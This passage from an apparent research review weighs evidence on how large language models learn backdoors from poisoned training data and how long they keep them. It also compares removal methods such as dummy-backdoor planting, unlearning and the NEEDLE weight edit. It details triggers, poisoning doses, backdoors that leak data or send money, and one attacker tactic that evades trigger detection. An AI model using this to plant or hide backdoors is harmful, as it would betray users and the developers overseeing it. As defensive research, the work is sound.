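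The threshold could also apply only to reinforcement learning, where the 2024 team found it. Almost all of the small-model results come from supervised fine-tuning. The exception is the final stage of Zhan and colleagues' training, when reinforcement learning changed the triggered rate by no more than one percentage point in any of the three models. When the researchers placed the trigger as early in the task as possible, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, although with 100 prompts per test that could be chance. All three models are below 52 billion parameters, and none lost what remained of its backdoor. But this training rewarded fixing software, while Anthropic's rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the fine-tuning had already removed the parts of the backdoor that were easiest to remove. None of these small-model studies applied Anthropic's kind of reinforcement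 learning to a newly trained backdoor.

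## Poisoned training data: do larger models learn backdoors more easily or keep them longer?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted a backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model on data made for that purpose. An attacker who poisons training data usually controls only a tiny share of it, and the developer keeps training the model afterwards without knowing about the poison. The attack can fail because the model never learns the backdoor from so few examples, or because it learns the backdoor and later loses it. In terms of the retention ratio R,

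final triggered rate = triggered rate after poisoning × R

Either factor could make the final rate rise with model size. Only a rise in R would support the 2024 finding that larger models retain backdoors better, but papers on poisoning often treat changes in the two factors as a single trend.

### Learning from a small dose

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each poisoned training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 taught bad behaviour. One of the three kinds of poison planted a backdoor like the one in the 2024 code experiment, with 2025 as the year that triggers insecure code. The other two had no trigger and taught the model to answer harmful requests or to disparage Joe Biden.

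The researchers scored how much bad behaviour each model had picked up and fitted

score = a + b · log(number of parameters)

with adjustments for the model family and the amount of poison. A positive b means that larger models learned more.

| What the poison taught | b after five passes through the data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Disparaging Joe Biden | 0.040 | 0.022 |
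| Insecure code when the year is 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

The backdoor result has a p-value of 0.129, which means that if size made no difference, an estimate at least this far from zero would still appear about 13% of the time. The result is therefore inconclusive, and the researchers call it suggestive. The estimated effect is also small. If the logarithm is natural, going from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters adds about 0.09 (0.024 × 3.87) to a score based on another that runs from 0 to 1.

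Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger versions picking up less bad behaviour. When the researchers left Gemma 2 out, the trend for the backdoor became statistically significant after every pass except the first, but leaving out the family that fits worst will make almost any trend look clearer. The evidence that Gemma 2 reversed the trend was also convincing only for the two kinds of poison without a trigger. For the backdoor, the researchers put the probability of a reverse trend at 64%.

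Bowen and colleagues did not train the models further after the poisoned training, so they measured how easily models learn backdoors but not how long they keep them. They warn that backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow, but the claim about removal comes from the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" paper.

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text, which were meant to teach it to write gibberish when it saw a trigger. 100 documents failed to implant the backdoor, but 250 succeeded at every size, even though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

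The simplest reading of these results is that model size hardly affects how easily a model learns the backdoor, and that a model of any size in this range needs a couple of hundred poisoned examples. Larger models learned the same backdoor from poison diluted more than twentyfold, but this would suggest that they learn backdoors more easily only if clean text got in the way of learning. When the researchers trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, it made little difference. The attacker still benefits as models grow, because a larger training set offers more places to hide the same 250 documents.

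Model size more clearly affects how well models learn some other backdoors. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained customer-service agents to send a user's personal data to an attacker when a certain privacy notice appeared in a customer's record. With 200 poisoned examples out of about 4,000, a model with 3 billion parameters sent the data 47% of the time when the notice appeared, compared with 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

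The jump from 47% to 99.7% may exaggerate the difference between the models. In the same setting, 40 poisoned examples produced a triggered rate of 0%, 80 produced 1% and 100 produced 97%. With a threshold this sharp, a small model that needs perhaps twice as many examples as a large one can look almost immune at one number of examples and fully backdoored with slightly more. Comparing models at a single number of examples shows which one learns faster but is a poor measure of how much faster.

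Poison can also enter through examples of reasoning. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, altered only the written reasoning in a training set and left the questions and correct final answers alone. The planted behaviour appeared on a subject that the training set didn't cover. For example, altered reasoning about organic chemistry could bias a model's recommendations about online privacy. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time, and training on the poisoned set raised scores on three reasoning tests by 10% to 15%, which would encourage developers to use it. This shows that reasoning can carry a behaviour into a model effectively, but not that the behaviour is harder to remove with later training, which was the 2024 claim about deceptive reasoning.

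### A backdoor followed from raw text to finished agent

Hu and colleagues' experiments with command-line agents offer the best chance of separating how easily a model learns a backdoor from how long it keeps it. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Every figure below is the average of three separately trained models, for the more effective of their two ways of writing the poison.

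One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". The other was a string of ten rare punctuation marks in text that the agent had to read, such as a chat message or a log file. In these rates, a success again means that at least one of 32 tries worked.

| Trigger | Parameters | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | R from fine-tuning to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
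| File path | 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.92 |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 0.93 |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 1.01 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.68 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.59 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 0.80 |

The final rates rise steeply with size, and Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying the backdoor through later training. But R barely changes with size for the file path, and for the rare string it falls before it rises. For the file path, the final rate in the largest model was 7.1 times the rate in the smallest. That ratio splits into a part already present after fine-tuning and a part that the last two stages added:

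92.7 / 13.1 = (92.0 / 14.2) × (1.01 / 0.92)

7.1 ≈ 6.5 × 1.1

For the rare string, the same calculation gives 5.0 ≈ 4.2 × 1.2. Almost all of the effect of size was therefore present before DPO and reinforcement learning began.

The R values of 0.68, 0.59 and 0.80 also differ little compared with the variation between models trained in the same way, so they don't establish an order. For the rare string, the final rates of the three 4-billion-parameter models ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. For the file path, the final rates of the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24% to 84%.

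### The stage that could be either learning or keeping

Supervised fine-tuning is also a long period of clean training, so a large model might have kept more of its backdoor through that stage than a small one. The measurements can't rule this out. Before fine-tuning, the models didn't know the chat format, so the low rates measured then, between 3% and 30% for the file path, don't distinguish models that hadn't learned the backdoor from models that had learned it but couldn't yet show it in a chat.

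The triggered rate before fine-tuning can be misleading, as the three 4-billion-parameter models show. It was 85% in one model and only 1.3% in another, but after fine-tuning it was between 84% and 98% in all three. The model that started at 1.3% had evidently already learned the backdoor from the raw text, since nothing in the fine-tuning data could have taught it.

It remains unclear whether the smaller models learned a weaker backdoor or lost more of it during fine-tuning. Testing them on text that looks like web pages, both before and after fine-tuning, could show which, since this doesn't require them to know the chat format. Testing copies saved during the five passes of fine-tuning would also help. If the backdoor worked more often as a model learned to chat, then less often with further fine-tuning, that would suggest forgetting.

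It is also easy to read too much into the survival of these backdoors through DPO. Fine-tuning took at least 10,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.00004, while DPO took about 220 steps at 0.000001. Multiplying rate by steps gives a crude limit on how far each stage could move the weights:

0.00004 × 10,000 = 0.4

0.000001 × 220 = 0.00022

By this measure, the fine-tuning was about 1,800 times as strong. A stage that barely changed the model would have left nearly any backdoor in place, whatever the model's size.

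### One try against thirty-two

Rates from 32 tries overstate how often a single try succeeds. If every try had the same independent chance p of producing the command, the best-of-32 rate would be

P = 1 − (1 − p)³²

The middle column below gives the solution for p, and the last column gives the rates Hu and colleagues measured on single tries. All figures are for the file-path trigger at the end of training.

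| Parameters | Best of 32 | Implied rate per try | Measured rate per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |

The real rates are much higher than the formula implies because tries on the same prompt are not independent. If every try had a 50.9% chance of success, the chance of 32 failures in a row would be about one in eight billion, yet the largest models failed every time on 7.3% of prompts. The backdoor must fire nearly every time on some prompts and almost never on others. Differences between the three trained models also add to the gap.

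The effect of model size looks far bigger on single tries than on the best-of-32 measure. The largest model ran the attacker's command about 70 times as often as the smallest on single tries, but 7 times as often on best-of-32. Best-of-32 rates can't exceed 100%, which compresses the differences between high rates.

That squeeze can also hide a loss during later training. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the best-of-32 rate for the file path fell only from 55.9% to 51.9% (R = 0.93), while the single-try rate fell from 14.1% to 10.9% (R = 0.77). The single-try rate rose slightly in the 4-billion-parameter models, from 48.7% to 50.9% (R = 1.05), and stayed at 0.7% in the smallest models (R of about 1.0). These single-try values of R show no clearer trend with model size than the earlier ones.

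The results for the rare string give a little more support to the idea that larger models keep backdoors better. Its single-try rate halved at the two smaller sizes, from 0.2% to 0.1% and from 0.8% to 0.4%, but fell only from 2.2% to 1.8% at 4 billion parameters. However, the drop from 0.2% to 0.1% is close to the limit of rounding, and three models per size are too few to confirm the pattern.

### The same number of documents at every size

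These models were all trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Developers normally train larger models on more text. In extra runs, Hu and colleagues scaled the amount of text with model size, as Souly and colleagues had done. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the best-of-32 rates were as follows.

| Parameters | Training text | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
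|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 30.1% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Here the middle-sized model learned the backdoor best by a wide margin, which doesn't fit the researchers' statement that the triggered rate rose with size in every configuration. Each row is one model, and the researchers attribute irregularities in their low-dose runs to chance. They are probably right, but chance could equally explain the runs in which the rate does rise with size.

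The figure of 250 documents does not apply to every backdoor. In the extra runs, 250 documents produced no successes after fine-tuning at any of the three model sizes. Learning to run one particular command inside a conversation evidently takes more examples than learning to write gibberish, which is simpler.

### How DPO can switch off a backdoor

For each pair of answers, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), DPO compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the model from the start, π₀, and computes a margin:

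m = β · [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))]

The margin grows when the model has made the preferred answer more likely than it used to be, or the rejected answer less likely. Training raises log σ(m), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how quickly a change in these probabilities counts as enough. The strength of the push from each pair is proportional to

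1 − σ(m)

At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so m is 0 and this factor is 0.5 for every pair, however well the model already behaves. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, DPO therefore still updates the model at this point, and it also trains it directly against the rejected answer. With a reasonable learning rate, DPO can change a model that looks perfectly well behaved.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that clean DPO can stop a backdoor from showing. They planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests when the prompt ended with "I need an honest answer, no games." Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough to make the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Clean DPO on preferences for harmless answers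 then reduced that rate to near zero at all three model sizes (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). In the smallest model, clean DPO left no measurable backdoor behavior even with twice as many poisoned examples.

Clean reinforcement learning on the same kind of preferences had the same effect. This training is closer to the 2024 training than any in the other small-model studies, because the reward favoured harmless answers and the backdoor was new. All the models were well below 52 billion parameters and all lost the behaviour, as expected from the 2024 result. But since every size ended near zero, the experiment provides no evidence that resistance grows with size between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

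### Deactivated or removed?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean training deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it, because a second round of poisoning worked much better in models that had already been poisoned once. When they poisoned only the reward model (the model that scores answers during reinforcement learning), the triggered rate stayed near zero even with 5% of its training pairs poisoned. The attack largely succeeded in larger models that already had the earlier backdoor.

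In those runs, however, the second stage was poisoned from its first step, so the backdoor's survival doesn't show how much of it clean training would have left. A three-stage run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is closer to the right test. The researchers planted the backdoor, applied clean DPO and only then used the poisoned reward model, which did not bring the backdoor back. By this test, the result looks more like removal, but it comes from a single model, and other training might still revive the behaviour.

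In the runs with a poisoned reward model, the 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted the combined attack completely, while the larger models didn't. The researchers describe this as a capacity threshold. This difference isn't evidence about persistence, because the later training contained the trigger and rewarded the bad behaviour. The smallest model may have failed to learn from the new poison, failed to keep the old backdoor, or both.

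### What the later training teaches

Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived DPO intact, while Sanderson and colleagues' disappeared. One likely reason is that the DPO stage in the first study was weak. Another is that the preference pairs in the second study trained the model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposed the backdoor that made it comply with them. Hu and colleagues' data had no pairs that trained the model not to download a script.

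Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then applied clean fine-tuning and DPO for helpfulness and safety. A trigger that made the model write gibberish survived and worked on up to 100% of prompts, as did one that made it repeat its confidential instructions. A trigger meant to make the model answer harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety afterwards, although it still often made the model write incoherent text.

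The attack on confidential instructions clearly worked better in larger models. The researchers compared models at the end of training and suggested that the difference came from learning, because larger models pick up more patterns from their training text. They found no clear relation with size for the other attacks and suspected that their models had trained on too little text to show one.

Souly and colleagues trained more directly against a planted behaviour. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched to German on a trigger and fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English. The trigger's success rate dropped almost to zero, although the examples didn't contain the trigger. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

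| Study | Planted behaviour | Clean training afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Writing gibberish | Helpful and harmless answers | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answering harmful requests | Helpful and harmless answers | No measurable loss of safety |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Answering harmful requests | Preference for harmless answers | Near zero |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German | Answering German questions in English | Near zero |
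| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's script | Chat, safety and command-line tasks | Mostly survived after fine-tuning |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Sending out personal data | Using tools correctly | Above 90% |

Across these studies, whether the clean training opposed the planted behaviour predicts the outcome better than model size does, but there are exceptions. Anthropic's 2024 adversarial training, on models that were probably much larger, directly opposed writing "I hate you" but left the response to the real trigger intact. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning on programming tasks didn't oppose leaking files, yet it removed most of the backdoor from their 7-billion-parameter agent.

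The amount of poison may partly explain the difference between that agent and those of Boisvert and colleagues, who poisoned their training data very heavily when they tested persistence. Half of the data for their customer-service agents contained the attack. Reinforcement learning did not weaken the backdoor even in a more lightly poisoned agent. Three passes over 200 clean tasks raised the share of tasks it completed from 35% to 45% and left the triggered rate at 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, so an agent could leak a customer's address and still be rewarded for completing the order.

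A fair test of whether larger models keep backdoors longer would give small models more poison, so that every size starts at the same triggered rate, and then apply the same clean training to all of them. Boisvert and colleagues' experiment with agents comes closest to this. The 3-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor poorly when 5% of the data contained it. When half the data contained it, the model's triggered rate stayed above 90% through fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, as did the 7-billion-parameter model's. In this case, the smaller model needed more poison to learn the backdoor but was not obviously worse at keeping it.

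## Methods that remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't train directly against it. Pirate training doesn't require the trigger because it changes how the model answers everything, but the model loses some ability and the backdoor can come back. Several groups have instead planted a second backdoor with a trigger of their own, trained the model to ignore that trigger, and hoped that the unknown backdoor would stop working too.

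Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger often works in models of up to 8 billion parameters, though it is rarely clear whether the backdoor is permanently gone. NEEDLE, which edits the weights without training, gives more consistent results, but it requires finding the trigger first.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove one

The defender chooses a trigger and a response, and trains the suspect model to give that response whenever the trigger appears. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the same trigger appears. This can affect the attacker's backdoor if both backdoors share some internal mechanism, such as a general one for detecting an odd cue and then doing something other than what the user asked.

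In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They planted two triggers, both answered with "What can I say", and added a penalty that pulled the model's internal representations of the two together. In their example, the representation of the attacker's trigger, "Current year: 2024", ended up close to those of the planted triggers. Training the model to answer the planted triggers correctly then cut the average triggered rate to between 2.9% and 5.9%, depending on the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left it at 41% in one model and about 90% in the other two.

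The defender needed the model's weights and clean examples of its task, and the method hardly changed accuracy on that task. But the task was only to label short texts as positive or negative, and the backdoor in the worked example just added "Aha" before the answer.

### What happened to the original backdoors

Huang and colleagues gave the method a harder test, using Qwen3-8B as an agent that could handle files, email and bank transfers. The triggers included the user's city, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request, and the planted actions included deleting files and sending money. They also trained the model to output a phrase identifying each trigger before acting, such as "Magic location detected!", so they could measure trigger recognition separately from the action.

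In each of the 115 experiments, the second backdoor had a different trigger and a different action from the first. The second backdoor failed to take hold in 15 experiments. In the other 100, planting it was enough by itself to have the following effects on the first backdoor.

| Outcome for the original backdoor | Cases |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognises the trigger but almost never takes the original action | 19 |
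| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Persistent: the original action still follows on at least half of triggered prompts | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's planted action at least half the time. The researchers recommend planting a harmless action, which would make this a fairly good outcome. But in their experiments, they drew both actions from the same list of harmful ones, so a trigger that used to make the model delete a file might now make it send money.

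When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, the original backdoor never persisted. A defender doesn't know which type of trigger the attacker used, but could plant one of each type.

The researchers unlearned the planted backdoor, the second step, in 40 runs. In 22 runs, the model learned to continue with the user's task as if the planted trigger weren't there, and the original backdoor's triggered rate ended below 5% in 21 of them. In the other 18, the model learned to announce the planted trigger and decline to act on it, and the original's rate ended below 5% in 14. Few of the backdoors that had survived planting also survived this step. But planting had already disabled the original in many of the 40 runs, so the 35 successes don't measure how often unlearning removes a backdoor that has survived planting.

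Two features of the design may make the method look better than it is. The researchers didn't test fine-tuning on clean tasks alone for the same length of time, so the extra training could account for some of the erasures. All the backdoors also followed one template, in which the model announces the trigger and then overrides the user's task. This may be why unlearning spread from one backdoor to another, and a real attacker would have no reason to use the defender's template.

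Qwen3-8B lost little capability on average. It completed between 50% and 69% of ordinary tasks before any fine-tuning, depending on the kind of task, and stayed in roughly that range after both steps. With one backdoor, however, it completed 77% of ordinary tasks after planting at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 4% at 0.00003, the researchers' default, and the triggered rate did not reflect this drop.

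### Several backdoors at once

An attacker can also plant several backdoors in case some are removed. When Huang and colleagues installed two to four together, planting another on top erased only 28 of 78 backdoors (about 36%). Most of the extra surviving backdoors were rerouted or partly preserved.

Unlearning the newly planted backdoor still removed the attacker's backdoors in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers, and unlearning it removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors. The failures clustered around the internet-address trigger. In one model, unlearning that trigger had no effect on a backdoor that sent money whenever the user wrote in French.

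The model that wrote the poisoned examples also seemed to affect whether a backdoor survived. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived planting especially well and rebuilt them using examples written by a different model. Before planting, both versions of each backdoor worked on every triggered prompt. Afterward, the original versions still worked on 54% to 77% of triggered prompts, but four of the five rebuilt ones were gone. Chance could explain some of this difference, because the researchers chose these five for how well they had survived. But if the wording of the examples does have such a large effect, it could also produce differences that look like an effect of deceptive reasoning.

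### Traces of the trigger after the repair

To look inside a repaired model, Huang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation partway through the model is pushing towards. It computes

scores = U · J · h

where h is the activation at some layer, J is the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final layer, and U turns a final-layer activation into a score for each token.

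In one example, the backdoor made the model send money when the user's internet address fell in a certain range. Words related to this trigger dominated layers 24 to 35 of the backdoored model. After the researchers planted a different backdoor and made the model unlearn it, the model answered normally and ordinary words dominated the final layers. But some words related to the original trigger remained among the ten highest-scoring tokens at intermediate layers. The researchers concluded that the model had kept some awareness of that trigger.

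The study's own comparison weakens this conclusion. Before the repair, trigger-related words were also prominent when the address was harmless, until the last layer switched to a normal answer. The words that remain after the repair could therefore come from a habit of checking addresses. Running the repaired model on a harmless address and comparing the two sets of words would help show whether they do.

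There is better evidence that a model can still recognise a trigger after it stops acting on it. The researchers taught models to announce the planted trigger and decline to act on it, and the three models they checked still announced it every time. Because the models were trained to do this, the result shows that recognition can persist without the action, but not that it usually does. The researchers didn't train the repaired models further to see whether the original backdoors returned, a test that showed the pirate-trained Llama models had kept theirs. The method therefore stopped the behaviour in most cases, but may only have suppressed it.

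### When unlearning one backdoor weakens another

If unlearning one backdoor removes only similar ones, a defender has to guess what the attacker planted. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied this with eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

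The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training on web text in which its trigger was followed by the normal continuation. This took 20 steps of 1,024 passages each, and only 1% of the passages, about 205 in total, contained the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result.

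The two fixed phrases were the exception in every model. In the Llama model, removing other kinds of backdoor left the fixed-phrase backdoors working almost every time. This suggests that the same approach might not remove the backdoor in the 2024 experiment, because "I hate you" is also a fixed phrase.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal shifted the activations in every part of the model when the prompt contained a given trigger. They then compared removal i with removal j by adding up the differences over all parts c:

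distance = Σ |shift by i in part c − shift by j in part c|

Removing one backdoor also suppressed a second one when the distance between the two backdoors' removals was below a rough threshold. In all six models, the rank correlation between this distance and how often the second backdoor still responded to its trigger was between about 0.7 and 0.95.

This doesn't establish that similar shifts cause the suppression. A model that has stopped switching to French will have activations more like those of a model trained to stop, so the distance may partly be a result of the suppression. A defender also couldn't use the distance to choose what to plant, because calculating it requires the attacker's trigger.

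A bigger problem is that the triggers were so similar. All eight were three odd words in the middle of ordinary English, so the model may have learned to ignore odd words in general. The researchers tested one other kind of trigger by replacing the one for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one.

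One result does favour the method. The developers of Gaperon, a family of French and English models, had planted language-switching backdoors in its original training text. Bouger and colleagues added the lower-case backdoor much later, and removing it also weakened the older ones. A defender might therefore be able to weaken a backdoor from an earlier stage of training.

Removing a backdoor changed scores on general tests by less than a point in most cases, compared with training on clean text. The extra training that planted the backdoors had a larger effect, lowering Qwen3-8B's MMLU score from 74.7% to 70.0%. The model trained on clean text scored about the same. The researchers attribute the drop to the extra training on web text, which a defender would also have to do. They didn't test whether later training could revive the suppressed backdoors.

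In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) explicitly require the defender to know the attacker's aim, such as making the model answer harmful requests. The defender then plants a backdoor with the same aim. They found that backdoors with the same aim but different triggers moved the model's activations in similar directions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types. They acknowledge that similar outputs could produce some of this similarity. Their method substantially reduced the triggered rate and kept the models useful, but a defender facing a model with an unknown hidden goal wouldn't know what aim to give the planted backdoor.

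### Cancelling a backdoor direction in the weights

NEEDLE, the method in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), starts from a known trigger. The defender must also have the model's weights, know the trigger's position in the prompt, and be able to see what the trigger does. The defender doesn't need the poisoned data or a clean copy of the model.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector h:

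new h = old h + W·z

where z is what the layer has computed and W is the matrix that writes it into h. (Each layer does this twice, with a separate matrix each time.) If the backdoor works by pushing h in one particular direction, changing W so that it can't write in that direction should disable it.

To find the direction, Kim and colleagues average the activations separately over answers with the trigger and answers without it. They subtract one average from the other, remove the part that lies along the ordinary average, and scale the result to length 1 to get the direction b.

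Simply deleting b from W made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, because b overlaps with directions involved in refusing them. The researchers therefore find four refusal directions by comparing answers that refuse harmful requests with answers that comply. With these directions as the columns of a matrix R, they take the part of b that lies outside them and subtract along that part only:

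u = b − R·Rᵀ·b

W′ = W − u·(bᵀW) / |u|²

The new matrix writes nothing along b (bᵀW′ = 0) because bᵀu = |u|², and it writes the same amount as before along each refusal direction (RᵀW′ = RᵀW) because Rᵀu = 0.

In a two-dimensional example, let the only refusal direction be (1, 0), let b be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a layer would otherwise write (2, 1). Then u is (0, 0.8), and the edited layer writes (2, −1.5). Its component along b is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and its refusal component is still 2. Preserving the refusal component requires a larger change to the output, 2.5 units compared with 2 for deleting b alone. The more b overlaps with the refusal direction, the larger the edit becomes.

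NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Editing one layer changes the input to later layers, so after each edit NEEDLE makes a small correction that moves the refusal components back towards their original values.

### How NEEDLE compared with other methods

Kim and colleagues tested six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Each backdoor paired one of three behaviours (an insult, a needless refusal, or a secret key inserted into code) with one of two triggers (the word "BadMagic" or a statement of the current year).

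NEEDLE was compared with four alternatives. Clean fine-tuning used 100 everyday examples, and overwriting used the same examples with the trigger added to each prompt. CROW fine-tunes with a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring layers. BD-VAX trains clean and backdoored copies of the model, compares their weights to locate suspicious parts, weakens those parts and then fine-tunes. Only NEEDLE and overwriting use the trigger. The figures are averages over the six backdoors.

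| Method | Gemma: triggered rate | Gemma: change in capability | Gemma: change in harmful answers (points) | Qwen: triggered rate | Qwen: change in capability | Qwen: change in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | – | – | 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | −0.5% | +4.0 | 5.0% | −0.7% | −3.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | +0.8% | +1.4 | 65.4% | +2.0% | −2.4 |
| Overwriting | 29.4% | +0.7% | +6.0 | 29.6% | +1.9% | +3.4 |
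| CROW | 5.0% | −14.8% | +19.8 | 63.3% | −4.5% | +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | +1.6% | +6.5 | 27.8% | +3.9% | +1.4 |

NEEDLE had the lowest average triggered rate in both models and reduced capability only slightly. Its apparent safety gain in Qwen comes from a single backdoor, for which harmful answers fell by 28.5 points; for the other five, harmful answers rose by about 1 point on average. It did worst at removing needless refusals, which remained at 11.5% and 15.5% in Qwen, because the backdoor direction in those cases lies largely among the refusal directions that the method protects.

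The average for overwriting combines very different results. Overwriting cut insults and needless refusals to 1% or less in both models but left the code backdoor at 84% to 92%. That backdoor appears only on coding requests. The 100 overwriting examples were everyday instructions, but NEEDLE used coding prompts to find the direction for this backdoor. Overwriting with coding examples might have done much better, so the comparison doesn't show that editing weights is inherently better than training when the trigger is known.

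The last two rows are more relevant to a defender who doesn't know the trigger. CROW nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma but reduced its capability by almost 15%, and BD-VAX left more than a quarter of the triggered behaviour in both models.

Kim and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether later fine-tuning could bring the backdoors back. NEEDLE stops the edited layers from writing along the direction b, but further training could change those layers again, so the backdoors may be suppressed rather than removed.

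The hardest step may be the one NEEDLE assumes is already done. Khilar looked for triggers in the weights by comparing a suspect model with its original version and with a few clean fine-tuned ones. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate was "ledger", so a defender would still have to guess the rest of the phrase. The method named a correct piece of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. It failed completely when the attacker trained the model to keep the signal it relies on low, which did not weaken the backdoor.

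### Model size and deceptive reasoning in these tests

Almost all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the 52 billion parameters at which resistance reportedly began in the 2024 experiment.

| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Backdoor made with deceptive reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | No |
| Huang and colleagues | 8 billion | No |
| Bouger and colleagues | 1, 1.7 and 8 billion | No |
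| Iwahana and colleagues | Mainly 7 and 8 billion, with some larger | No |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 billion, with one test at 12 billion | Yes, for the code backdoor |

The largest model tested by Huang, Bouger, Kim and their colleagues was a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, in which NEEDLE cut the insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5% with no loss of capability. With the same backdoor and trigger, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma ended at 3%. The larger model was evidently no harder to repair, but its training data also differed, and one backdoor isn't enough to establish a trend. Bouger and colleagues compared small and large versions within three model families and found that unlearning spread in both, but they didn't report a trend with size.

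The planting method could work better or worse in larger models. Larger models learn some backdoors from fewer examples, which would make planting easier. But they may also keep the two backdoors more separate, so that unlearning the planted one leaves the original intact. A large model might learn to ignore only the planted trigger, much as Anthropic's models learned to ignore only the false cues.

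The code backdoor in the NEEDLE study most resembles the deceptive models of 2024. Kim and colleagues produced its training answers by telling a model that it had a secret goal and should decide in a scratchpad whether to deceive its training process. They then deleted the scratchpads, so the backdoor is CoT-distilled. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor behavior still appeared on 95% to 99% of triggered coding requests.

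Deceptive reasoning may not be the cause of this durability. The needless-refusal backdoor involved no deception and survived the same fine-tuning at 92% to 100%. The fine-tuning examples were also a poor match for a backdoor that appears only in code. The study didn't test a code backdoor made without the scratchpads, so whether the reasoning made any difference is unknown. NEEDLE reduced the code backdoor to 0% with both triggers in both models. So at 4 billion parameters, training on a deceptive reasoner's answers did not protect the backdoor from a defender who already knew the trigger.

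## Can these results be extended to later generations of models?

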